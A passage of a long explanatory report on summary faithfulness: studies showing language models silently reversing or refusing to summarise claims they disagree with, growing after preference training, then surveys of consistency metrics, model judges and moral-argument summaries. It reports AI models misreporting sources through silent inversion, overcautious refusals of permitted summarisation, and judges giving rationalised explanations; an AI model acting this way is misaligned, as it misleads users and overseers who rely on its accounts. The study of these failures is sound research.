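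Ordinary errors alone should affect both versions about equally, leaving a gap near zero. Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 points to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model was faithful only to the agreeable version in 311 pairs and only to the disagreeable version in 7, so ordinary errors can explain little of its gap.

| Model | Faithful, agreeable claims | Faithful, disagreeable claims | Gap (points) | Silent inversions on safety topics |
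|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 1.3% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 8.3% |

The last column gives the share of disagreeable claims on safety topics that the model reversed without notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Tulu 3 have nearly the same gap but fail in very different ways. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the disagreeable documents on safety topics, and on facts and mathematics it usually added a correction. Refusals and corrections make up at least three quarters of its failures, so most of its readers could tell that something was wrong, while readers of Tulu 3's summaries usually could not.

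Larger models had larger gaps within most families, and Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. The comparison between the 8B and 70B Llama models supports this. The pattern is weaker across companies, since DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than Llama 3.1 70B, had a gap of only 15.8.

### What training adds

Developers train an assistant in stages, and the gap grows at some of them more than at others.

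1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests.
3. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. The method used here is direct preference optimization, or DPO.
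4. In a last stage, it earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

The makers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 publish checkpoints from the later stages, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap after each.

| Model | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after preference training | Gap in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
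| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in all four models, and the last training stage did little to close it. On safety topics, Tulu 3 70B's faithfulness to disagreeable claims fell from 90.9% to 36.3% during preference training, and its silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from hedging, which a reader might notice, to inversion, which a reader can't. Their figures for this model don't quite fit that description, because hedges were already rarer than inversions before preference training, and they rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. Preference training made inversions, the worst kind of failure, far more common without reducing hedges.

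### The proposed cause

The researchers think preference data mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer because repeating a harmful claim looks harmful. The model then learns to avoid such claims even when a user only wants to know what a document says.

They tested part of this by training two models from Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3's data and methods, one on all the data and one without the safety examples. For the second, a classifier removed any example in which the assistant refused, warned or moralised.

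| | All data | Safety examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on safety topics after fine-tuning | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Gap on safety topics after preference training | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Gap on facts and mathematics after preference training | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Gap over all topics after preference training | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Score on safety tests after preference training | 80.1 | 48.4 |

Safety training appears to play a smaller role in override on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues claim when they call it a primary driver. In the experiment, removing the safety examples greatly lowered the model's score on safety tests but cut the gap on those topics by only 7.5 points, less than a fifth. Preference training still added 18 points to that gap without the safety examples, compared with 23.3 with them. Most of the effect must therefore come from something else, perhaps remaining data that reward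 true and helpful answers in general. That would also explain why the gap on mathematics is so large.

A second test weakens the explanation further. A reward model is a program that scores answers as the people or models who labelled the preference data would. Zahraei and colleagues gave Tulu 3's reward model 1,880 pairs of template answers, each with one faithful and one unfaithful answer. It preferred the faithful answer in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on contested ones. It usually preferred the unfaithful answer only on false statements of plain fact, in about 77% of pairs. The researchers accept that "the simple story that it rewards override is wrong".

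The evidence is mixed. When researchers used a reward model to score summaries that models had written during preference training, it tended to give unfaithful summaries higher scores on safety topics at every step, though most of the differences in one of the two runs weren't significant. The researchers suggest that these summaries scored well for their quality because they were fluent corrections of the source.

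The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 when Tulu 3 8B's preference training was repeated with 1,119 pairs that favored faithful summaries of documents the model disagreed with. Nobody measured whether the retrained model became less safe in other ways.

### Contested moral and political claims

The 306 pairs on contested subjects were a control, with 102 on history and morality, 102 on politics, and 102 on open scientific questions such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness. Zahraei and colleagues expected no gap on them because a model shouldn't override a claim unless its training strongly favours the opposite.

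The direct summaries fit that expectation. Every model faithfully reported at least 86.6% of the claims it disagreed with, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 98.4%. No gap was larger than five points.

However, some of the claims are about questions that aren't really contested. One is that the Armenian genocide is a disputed claim exaggerated for political purposes, and another is that slavery provided enslaved people with food, shelter and protection. A model's training surely favours the opposite view in both cases, so if the explanation is right, the model should override the source there. The published figures don't separate these pairs from the rest, and an average above 86.6% could include several failures.

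The researchers then told the models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. Most stayed faithful on contested subjects, but faithfulness fell to between 77% and 80% for two early Tulu 3 8B checkpoints and from 98.4% to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude's faithfulness to the agreeable versions was only two points higher, so it was reacting to something that both versions shared. The last figure is therefore not evidence that Claude rejects certain moral or political views. The judge found an argument that the document was misinformation, satire or otherwise untrustworthy in 46.4% of Claude's reasoning on the disagreeable versions. In one summary, Claude described a "purportedly large-scale collaboration" that claimed to have confirmed that nuclear energy was essential, and added that the document gave no specific data.

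That suspicion was justified, because the researchers had made the documents up. Many are also implausible. For example, no international study can confirm that schools should teach only abstinence, since that is a question of values. A careful human reader might have described such a document the same way, but a summary like that still gives its reader less information about what the document claims.

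A real moral essay doesn't have this flaw, because it argues in its author's name and doesn't present its conclusion as a laboratory result. The 30.7% is therefore not an estimate for moral essays, but the study does show that prompting a model to reason first can move it from reporting nearly every such claim to distancing itself from most of them. Many current assistants reason before answering by default, and the study didn't test whether that has the same effect.

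The gap would also miss a model that treats every moral essay with suspicion, whichever side the essay takes. Such a model has a gap of zero but summarises moral essays poorly.

The results on safety topics are more worrying for moral texts, because moral and historical documents often report prejudice. Direct summaries of disagreeable claims about groups of people were 25.2% faithful for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 58.9% for GPT-4o. A historian summarising parliamentary speeches in defence of slavery, or a lawyer summarising a hate-speech case, needs an accurate account of what the speakers claimed.

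The judge's rules also fit moral texts badly. They count "according to the document" as a hedge, on the grounds that the documents assert their claims as fact. But a summary of an essay should report conclusions with "the author argues that", because otherwise the author's opinion would look like the model's.

### How far the results reach

FAITHCONFLICT's documents are about a thousandth the length of the 300,000-word record. Each states its central claim in three places, and a one-sentence summary can hardly leave that claim out. A model summarizing a long record could override a claim by leaving it out, and this would look like any other omission.

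Refusals may also be harder to notice in long documents. If a model summarises a record in 100 pieces and refuses one, the merged summary may show no trace of the refusal. Claude 3 Opus's refusals in FABLES were easier to notice because they came at the merging stage and left no final summary.

The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. Five people labelled 100 outputs, and their majority agreed with the judge every time on whether a summary was faithful, but that sample is small and came from one model. Each model also produced only one summary per document, so a rate on a group of 52 pairs could be off by ten points or more.

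Zahraei and colleagues also used real documents, 328 health posts from Reddit averaging 38 words. Depending on the model, 37.2% to 45.7% of direct summaries were unfaithful. Silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses, and hedging was the most common failure. The researchers think this is because the Reddit posts are worded less forcefully than the invented studies. That would fit earlier work in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* on how the certainty a text expresses affects whether a model follows it.

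The paper calls the Reddit rates a lower bound on override, but they could easily be too high. The posts have no matched versions that the model agrees with, so the rates include ordinary errors and some hedges that merely attribute a claim to its writer.

### Whether a model should correct its source

One could argue that a model helps parents if it changes "stomachs" to "backs" when summarising a leaflet that says babies should sleep on their stomachs. Repeating that advice could kill a child, and few readers will check the original, so the summary may be the last chance to stop the error.

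The case for correcting the source is strong when someone wants to know what to do. A parent who asks how a baby should sleep ought to get the right answer, whatever a leaflet says. Zahraei and colleagues also distinguish asking what a document claims from asking for advice, and defend faithfulness only in the first case.

The case for silently correcting a source is much weaker when someone wants to know what the document says, and safety can depend on the answer. Suppose a health agency has a model summarise 5,000 parenting leaflets to find the harmful ones. If the model silently reversed the advice in a leaflet that recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, the leaflet would appear sound and the agency would leave it in circulation. Only the agency's staff, who were in no danger, would see the correction, and parents would still have the harmful leaflet.

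The model can also be wrong. A model trained before a report overturned accepted advice is likely to mistake that report for misinformation. If summaries restore the old advice without saying so, people who rely on them will learn of the change later than others.

A separate disclaimer addresses most of the concern about repeating a claim the model disputes. Readers get both the claim and the warning, and those who think the model is out of date can check. But disclaimers were uncommon in the tests, and a badly worded prompt can remove them. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. GPT-4o's faithfulness to disagreeable claims rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 66.7% to 75.5%, but four of the fifteen models did worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported prejudiced claims with a disclaimer attached,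 and once the prompt ruled disclaimers out, its faithfulness on claims about groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A better prompt would ask for the claim as written and allow a note beneath it.

Disclaimers can also mislead readers. In hierarchical merging, a note attached to the summary of one piece of the document could end up in the final summary as if the source had written it. A model that adds notes to only one side's arguments also slants its account of the debate, even if each note is accurate.

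Notes that disagree with the source are hardest to justify for moral claims. A model can cite medical evidence in a note about babies, but a note calling an ethical conclusion "controversial" mostly tells the reader that some people disagree. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), which tested prompts for preserving the moral language of news articles, expert reviewers stressed keeping quoted text and warned against adding or altering moral framing. Quoting an author's moral conclusion is probably safer than commenting on it.

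### Overriding statement 4

Statement 4 of the fish essay concludes that most people in rich countries "have some reason to stop eating fish, though perhaps no duty". This could conflict with a model's training, which includes a lot of advice to eat fish for health. An open response would report the conclusion and add a note that many dietary guidelines recommend fish. The note is irrelevant because the essay is about ethics, but the reader can see that and ignore it.

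An override could also be very hard to notice. The summary "The author concludes that most people have no duty to stop eating fish" uses the essay's own words, but it omits the essay's conclusion, that there is a reason to stop, and presents a tentative concession as the main point. A reader would think the essay defends eating fish.

To find out whether that summary was an override or a careless error, a tester would need a second version of the essay, as in FAITHCONFLICT. It would be better for this version to keep the reasoning and change the animal. If it reversed statement 4 instead, statements 1 to 3 would support a conclusion the essay no longer draws, and a model might misreport the conclusion for that reason. If a model reports that people have some reason to stop eating octopus but turns the same conclusion about fish into "no duty", and does so across many such pairs, carelessness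 is an unlikely explanation.

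## How factual consistency is measured, and what the scores miss

Researchers usually grade long-document summaries with factual-consistency metrics, which automatically score how well a source supports its summary. Wan and colleagues used MiniCheck, Ou and Lapata used AlignScore, and Liu and colleagues used prompts to GPT-5.4. Each kind of metric can catch some errors but not others.

### Shared words

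ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference, meaning a summary that a person wrote of the same source. Its simplest version uses three formulas:

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Fish probably feel pain". The summary "Fish probably feel no pain" contains all four of those words and one more, so its word-overlap recall is 1, its precision is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. "It is likely that fish suffer" shares only the word "fish" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.2, even though it reports the claim correctly and the first summary reverses it.

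Malin and colleagues point out that ROUGE ignores synonyms and gives connecting words as much weight as the words that carry the meaning. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These metrics recognise synonyms, but they can still give a high score to two sentences that make different claims about the same subject. Both kinds of metric also need a reference summary, and somebody has to read the source document to write one.

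### Entailment

Entailment metrics compare the summary directly with the source. A passage entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the sentence. An entailment model learns from labelled examples to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and its output can serve as a support score from 0 to 1.

Most of these models can't take in a long document. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a procedure from earlier work to get around this:

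1. A program splits the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For each summary sentence, it finds the K source sentences that are closest in meaning. It adds the neighbouring sentences to each one to make K passages.
3. The metric scores the summary sentence against each passage.
4. The highest of these scores becomes the score of the summary sentence.
5. The average over all the summary's sentences becomes the score of the summary.

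In symbols, where M is the metric, d₁ to d_K are the passages found for sentence s, and the summary S has m sentences:

score(s) = max[M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)]

score(S) = [score(s₁) + … + score(s_m)] ÷ m

Here is the calculation for a three-sentence summary of the fish essay, using invented scores and four of the essay's statements as the passages.

| Summary sentence | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 | Highest |
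|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish probably feel pain." | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| "Most people in rich countries can eat well without fish." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| "People everywhere have some reason to stop eating fish." | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The summary's score is (0.96 + 0.98 + 0.70) ÷ 3 = 0.88, although the third sentence is wrong. The essay's conclusion covers most people in rich countries, and statement 5 exempts people who depend on fishing to live. Statement 5 scored only 0.05, but the formula keeps just the highest score, so a contradiction elsewhere in the source has no effect.

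Averaging the sentence scores then shrinks the remaining drop. A summary with nine good sentences at 0.97 and this one at 0.70 would score 0.94.

### What length does to the formula

Length causes two problems that push the score in opposite directions. The first is that the evidence for a sentence may be spread over distant passages. Suppose page 40 of a planning record names Hart as the chair of the committee, and page 310 reports that the chair voted against the plan. "Hart voted against the plan" is faithful, but neither passage supports it alone. Both passages get low scores, and since the formula takes the higher one, the sentence scores low too.

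Mujahid and colleagues used MiniCheck to score expert-written summaries of science fiction stories. The average score was 0.11 when the checker was given only the matched sentences, 0.15 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.19 with two. It was 0.56 in the main experiment, where they used MiniCheck's longer window to supply the full document. The summaries were the same each time, so the low scores probably came from missing evidence rather than errors in the summaries.

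The second problem is that a long source contains more passages that seem to support a false sentence. Suppose a false sentence has one chance in 1,000 of getting a high score from any single unrelated passage. The chance that at least one of n passages gives it a high score is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is 1.2% for the 12 passages of a 6,000-word paper and 45% for the 600 passages of a 300,000-word record. The numbers are invented and assume that passages are independent. Checking only the K closest passages leaves fewer chances for error, but those passages are also the most likely to mislead, like the page about the campaign group's fishing ban.

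Mujahid and colleagues also measured how closely each summary sentence resembled the source as a whole. Sentences that resembled much of the source got lower consistency scores in summaries of court judgments and, to a lesser extent, stories. The researchers think such sentences are general statements whose evidence is scattered across the source. In answers based on several computer science papers, these sentences got higher scores, perhaps because the papers repeat one another. Nobody checked which sentences were correct, so some of the low scores could reflect errors in broad statements.

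### Seven edits that should not matter

The main experiment tested whether rewording a summary without changing its meaning affects its metric scores. GPT-4o rewrote 711 summaries in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms. The average source length ranged from 6,131 to 14,652 tokens across groups, so even the longest group averaged about one twenty-seventh the length of the 300,000-word record.

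The table gives the average scores of six metrics on summaries of 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. BARTScore estimates how probable the summary is given the source. The two SummaC metrics test whether the source entails the summary, and AlignScore combines entailment with related tasks. UniEval treats evaluation as question answering, and MiniCheck is a small model trained to check claims.

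| Metric | Original | Para-phrased | Simpler sentences | Synonyms | Less varied words | More concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
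| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval hardly changed under six of the seven edits. BARTScore fell by more than half when GPT-4o swapped in synonyms, and AlignScore and SummaC-Conv dropped by about a quarter or more after a paraphrase. The averages moved less on the other two collections. BARTScore looked steady there, but it started at 0.03 and had almost no room to fall.

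In the last column, GPT-4o was supposed to add negations that left the meaning unchanged, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but it seems to have reversed many of the facts. An entailment model found that 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, against at most about 5% for any other edit. MiniCheck and UniEval scores fell by half on the negated summaries, and Mujahid and colleagues count this as the two metrics' main weakness. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory alone while the whole summary keeps its meaning. But in the example they print, certain programs learn from observations of fluids in the original, and in the negated version they do not.

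No person labelled the negated summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the metrics scored them correctly. If many of the summaries were false, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave them lower scores, and the metrics whose scores barely changed failed. On the science fiction stories, AlignScore rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after the negations, and SummaC-Conv fell only from 0.23 to 0.22.

The raw scores are also hard to interpret. On the same expert-written summaries of stories, UniEval averaged 0.68 and AlignScore averaged 0.18. Anyone who used AlignScore with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject most of these summaries.

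### Questions and answers

Question-answering metrics test consistency by generating questions that the summary answers, looking for answers to the same questions in the source, and comparing the two sets of answers. They test coverage by generating questions from the source and checking whether the summary answers them. In versions from 2020 and 2021, most questions were about names, dates and other short facts. According to Malin and colleagues, these versions fail whenever the questions or the answers are poor.

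Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, replaced the older programs with language models and added "how" and "why" questions. The two scores are

coverage = questions from the source that the summary answers ÷ all questions from the source

consistency = sum of the answer similarities above 0.6 ÷ all questions from the summary

A similarity of 0.6 or less counts as zero. If five pairs of answers have similarities of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the consistency score is 2.7 ÷ 5 = 0.54.

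The score depends on how the program compares answers. One option is ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Suppose the question is whether people have a duty to stop eating fish, and the essay's answer is "perhaps no duty" while the summary's is "no duty". The answers share two words, which gives an F1 of 0.8, so dropping "perhaps" lowers the score on that question by only 0.2.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The main result for consistency, 0.683, comes from short news articles. On research papers the best figure was 0.485, and on government reports the three versions of the score reached only 0.03, 0.12 and 0.27.

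These values measure how closely a score's ranking of the twelve systems that wrote the summaries matches the human raters' ranking. A tau of 0.485 means that, of the 66 possible pairs of systems, the score put 49 in the same order as the raters and 17 in the opposite order. A tau of 0.03 means that 34 pairs matched and 32 did not, which is close to chance. Coverage did better on the government reports, with a tau of 0.515. Even a high tau would not show that the score is reliable for a particular summary.

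The documents were also probably shorter than the study suggests. It gives averages of about 27,000 words for the papers and the reports. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) lists 5,906 words for papers and 7,551 for reports in collections with the same names. The larger figures look like character counts.

The program wrote six to twelve questions per document, and three evaluators checked them. They judged that 92% of the questions asked for key information and 98% could be answered from the source, but only 60% of the sets covered everything a summary should address. If a 600-page record has 500 important claims and each question tests one, twelve questions test 2.4% of them.

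Question-based scoring lets a user see which questions a summary failed. Nguyen and colleagues gave the failed questions back to a model and asked it to revise the summary. On patent summaries with low coverage, average coverage rose from 0.43 to 0.79, but a gain was likely because the model had seen the failed questions before the same method scored the revised summaries. On research papers, revision raised coverage from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73.

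### Separate claims

Claim-based metrics use a program to measure precision by checking a summary one claim at a time, as Kim and colleagues did with human readers. This shows where the errors are, and a long sentence with one wrong detail is no longer scored as entirely right or entirely wrong.

Splitting can also remove the error. "The council rejected the plan because the fire service objected" becomes "The council rejected the plan" and "The fire service objected". If the council really rejected the plan over its cost, both claims match the record, and neither contains the false "because". A careless split can drop a "perhaps" in the same way.

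### Model judges

A model judge can process an entire long source, follow instructions about what to look for and explain its verdict. Malin and colleagues found that model judges often match human ratings better than other metrics do. But the judges' accuracy can change with the order of the source documents, and their explanations are less informative than they appear.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a judge's explanation gives the real reason for its verdict. In most of their tests, a model wrote two paraphrases of one summary, so neither was better. The researchers then changed only the labels, which credited one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences. If changing the labels changes the verdict, the labels caused the change, and an explanation that cites accuracy or detail is a rationalisation.

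They compared three ways of asking five small open models for a verdict:

- With a direct question, the judges almost never called the two summaries equal. When they first saw false labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Padding one summary with redundant text raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points, and so did giving it a more confident tone.
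- With instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, the judges recognised most of the equal pairs. But padding and confidence had more effect than before, at 8 to 14 points.
- With instructions to write down quotations as evidence, then score, then decide, they changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases, and padding and confidence moved it by 2 points at most.

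Explanations also changed when the verdict did not, and their wording often matched the label or style the researchers had added. The second result is the most worrying, because asking a judge to reason by criteria is common.

The third result is limited because the two summaries were always equally good, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored perfectly. The evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties, and the test doesn't measure whether they would notice a real error. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the documents were at most 1,200 tokens long, and the paper gives no margins of error. Quotations are still useful for long sources, however they affect the verdict, because a reader can check them by searching the source, which isn't possible with a general remark about accuracy.

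### The human standard

Researchers validate all these metrics against human labels, so mistakes in the labels affect which metric they choose. Labels for long summaries are also scarce. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers that tested systems on long summaries, which they define as 150 words or more, and found that 73% did not have people evaluate those summaries. Of the 44 that did, only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

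Most of those papers asked annotators for one rating of the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues compared this with judging whether each clause was faithful and reporting the share of clauses that were.

Three annotators per item judged 120 summaries both ways. The source stories averaged 5,194 words and the medical papers 3,092. The table gives the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale, where a smaller number means closer agreement.

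| Source | Rating the whole summary | Judging each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Annotators agree more partly because the average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. Higher agreement doesn't mean the scores are accurate, since three annotators who all miss the same error agree perfectly. Both methods rank the systems in the same order, so the main benefit of the yes-or-no answers is a more precise score from few annotators.

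Judging a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (a tau of 0.89). This would save less time on a 600-page record, where reading takes longer than judging. Showing annotators the matching source sentences helped only when the summary was mostly correct and copied heavily from the source.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found a problem with the labels. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so its label should equal the lowest of its sentence labels. They suspected that annotators approve a summary when most of it is right. If two of three sentences are faithful, the usual definition gives 0 and the average gives 0.67, which is easy to round up to "faithful".

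Five open models judged every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. The researchers checked whether the human labels correlated more strongly with the average of these judgments or with the lowest one. The average correlated more strongly for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. Neither rule predicted the labels well, since the highest correlation was 0.47.

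Model errors could also explain the pattern. The strict rule fails a summary over a single false alarm, as *LongNovel*'s piece-by-piece check did, so these errors make the rule look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the models' error rates would have to be to explain the pattern. They then checked the models against hand labels for 492 sentences, and all five had error rates below that threshold.

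All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labeled "faithful", depending on the collection. The researchers manually checked 78 of the flagged sentences, which gives more direct evidence, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The same thing happens within sentences. Zhang and colleagues took two collections in which people had labelled each sentence and had models judge the smaller claims inside each one. The human labels again followed the average of those judgments. A sentence labelled "faithful" may therefore contain an unfaithful claim. Judging each clause separately should help, but a clause can also contain more than one claim.

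If human labels behave like averages, ranking metrics by how well they match those labels will favor a metric that averages over one that fails a summary for a single error, even though the second fits the definition. The difference between the two metrics' scores grows with the length of the summary. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, a summary of 40 claims has an expected precision of 98% but only a 45% chance of containing no errors. The labelled summaries in this study averaged between two and nine sentences.

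### Supported, but not what the reader asked for

Even if every metric described so far worked perfectly, it could still miss a summary that answers the wrong question. Kim and Kim (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, using 1,024 questions built from physics, biology and history textbooks. Each question had several correct explanations but asked for only one kind. For example, a student might ask for the economic causes of Rome's fall. A response that adds the military causes is accurate but doesn't follow the request.

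To score a response, a model judge worked through a list of the valid explanations and marked those it contained:

perspective precision = requested explanations included ÷ all explanations included

perspective recall = requested explanations included ÷ all requested explanations

A separate score measured the share of the response's claims that the textbook facts supported. Even when GPT-5 received only the facts for the requested explanation, its perspective recall was 79% and its precision 49%, so the question hadn't asked for about half of the explanations it gave. Telling the models what to leave out raised GPT-5's precision only to 52% and lowered precision for the other three models tested.

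Another test came closer to the conditions of a long document, which usually contains all the perspectives. The researchers gave the models equal amounts of text on the requested explanation and on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of supported claims was 70%, up from 64% when it received only the relevant text, but its perspective precision fell from 48% to 39%. Judging by support alone would therefore favor the response that drifted further from the question.

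The study tested question answering on short textbook facts, so the rates don't apply to summaries. People checked a sample of the judge's decisions about explanations and agreed with 82.7% of them, but nobody checked its decisions about support. The gap between the two scores should still exist for summaries. For example, if a council asks what an inquiry found about costs, a summary mostly about safety can have 100% precision.

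### Which metrics can catch which errors

The last table shows which errors each kind of metric can detect in principle. "Yes" means the metric would catch the error if every part of it worked and it had the right passages. "Partly" means it would catch only some cases.

| Error in the summary | Word overlap | Entailment | Question answering | Separate claims | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
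| Invented detail | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong person, cause or order | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Silent inversion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost hedge or wider scope | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Omission, including a dropped exception | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Misleading emphasis | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Content outside the request | No | No | No | No | Partly |

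Question-answering metrics catch an omission only if the questions come from the source and one of them covers the missing claim. Entailment metrics can reject "Fish feel pain" when the source reads "Fish probably feel pain", but they can't catch a summary that states a claim too broadly when the words limiting that claim are in another chapter.

The model judge's column looks best because the judge can be prompted to check for anything, but most of its entries depend on that prompt. A judge may also share the bias that led the summarising model to reverse a claim, and so score the reversal as faithful. Specialised tools such as omission detectors and the certainty judge cover some of the gaps, but no program can score emphasis until someone who knows the source has decided how much weight each point should get.

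## Summaries of moral arguments

Most of the metrics above check one claim at a time. A moral argument is a set of claims that support or limit each other, so a summary can report several of them correctly and still misreport the argument.

### What a summary has to keep

A reader needs seven things to know what an author concluded, why, and how far the conclusion goes. The table shows where each appears in the fish essay.

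| Element | In the fish essay | What happens if the summary drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Statements 1 to 3 | The conclusion looks like a bare opinion |
| Link from premises to conclusion | The "so" in statement 4 | The premises look like unrelated facts |
| Moral force | "Some reason", "perhaps no duty" | Mild advice can turn into a demand, or a demand into advice |
| Exceptions | People who depend on fishing to live | Readers apply the conclusion to people the author left out |
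| Conceded objections | Wild fish might otherwise die as painfully | The argument looks safer than the author thinks it is |
| Weight of competing considerations | A "strong" justification; "much" of its force | Readers can't tell which consideration wins |
| Whose view it is | The author's own | Readers credit the view to the wrong person |

The strength of a moral claim needs the most care because everyday words blur the differences between levels. An act is permitted if it isn't wrong. A person has some reason to do something if a consideration counts in its favour, even if others outweigh it, and a duty to do it if not doing it would be wrong. According to statement 4, most people in rich countries have a reason to stop eating fish but may be permitted to continue. "Should" can express either a reason or a duty, so a summary that uses it leaves readers to guess which is meant. The studies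 of scientific summaries looked for descriptions that had become advice. Moral essays are already full of advice, so checks of their summaries need to look for changes in the strength of claims.

A summary of a long ethics book can easily lose track of which positions the author holds, because authors in ethics spend many pages on positions they reject. If chapter 4 sets out an opponent's case and chapter 7 answers it, a model that summarises the book in pieces could present the opponent's case as the author's own, since the piece containing chapter 4 may not include the answer.

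### Two summaries with the same score

When the first section scored a summary of the essay, it counted each of the six statements as one claim. Statements 2 and 4 each contain two, which a reader can check separately:

- Statement 2: fish probably feel pain, and the evidence is disputed.
- Statement 4: most people in rich countries have some reason to stop eating fish, and perhaps they have no duty to.

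That makes eight claims. Summary A keeps statements 1 to 4, and Summary B keeps statements 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Coverage | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Missing | The exception and the conceded objection | The principle about suffering, and the premise that people can eat well without fish |

Summary A makes the argument look strong because it gives a principle, two facts and a modest conclusion, with nothing that counts against the conclusion. Summary B makes the argument look weak because its only support is a disputed fact about pain, followed immediately by an exception and an objection. The reader never learns why fish pain would give anyone a reason to change their diet.

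A summary that omits two of the eight claims gets the same scores whichever two it omits, and there are 28 possible pairs. One such summary omits the principle about suffering and the claim that people have some reason to stop, but keeps "perhaps no duty". It misleads readers in the same way as the override of statement 4 described earlier.

Weighting the claims could give A and B different scores, but which one scored higher would depend on the weights. If the exception and the objection count double, A scores 60% and B scores 80%. If the two premises missing from B count double instead, the scores swap.

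It isn't known which kind of summary models write more often. Elaraby and Litman found that models kept the rulings in court opinions better than the reasons, which suggests that kind B is more common. But Salle and colleagues found that coding agents mostly lost exclusions, which suggests that kind A is more common.

### A summary that changes certainty, scope and force

Summary C is a single sentence: "Because fish feel pain, people should stop eating fish." It drops "probably" and the dispute over the evidence, which overstates the certainty. It changes "most people in rich countries" to "people", which widens the scope to include people whom statement 5 exempts. It changes "some reason, though perhaps no duty" to "should", which makes the force stronger. It also leaves out the principle about suffering, so the author appears to think that pain alone settles the question.

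The table gives a judgment of which checks would notice each change.

| Check | Certainty | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
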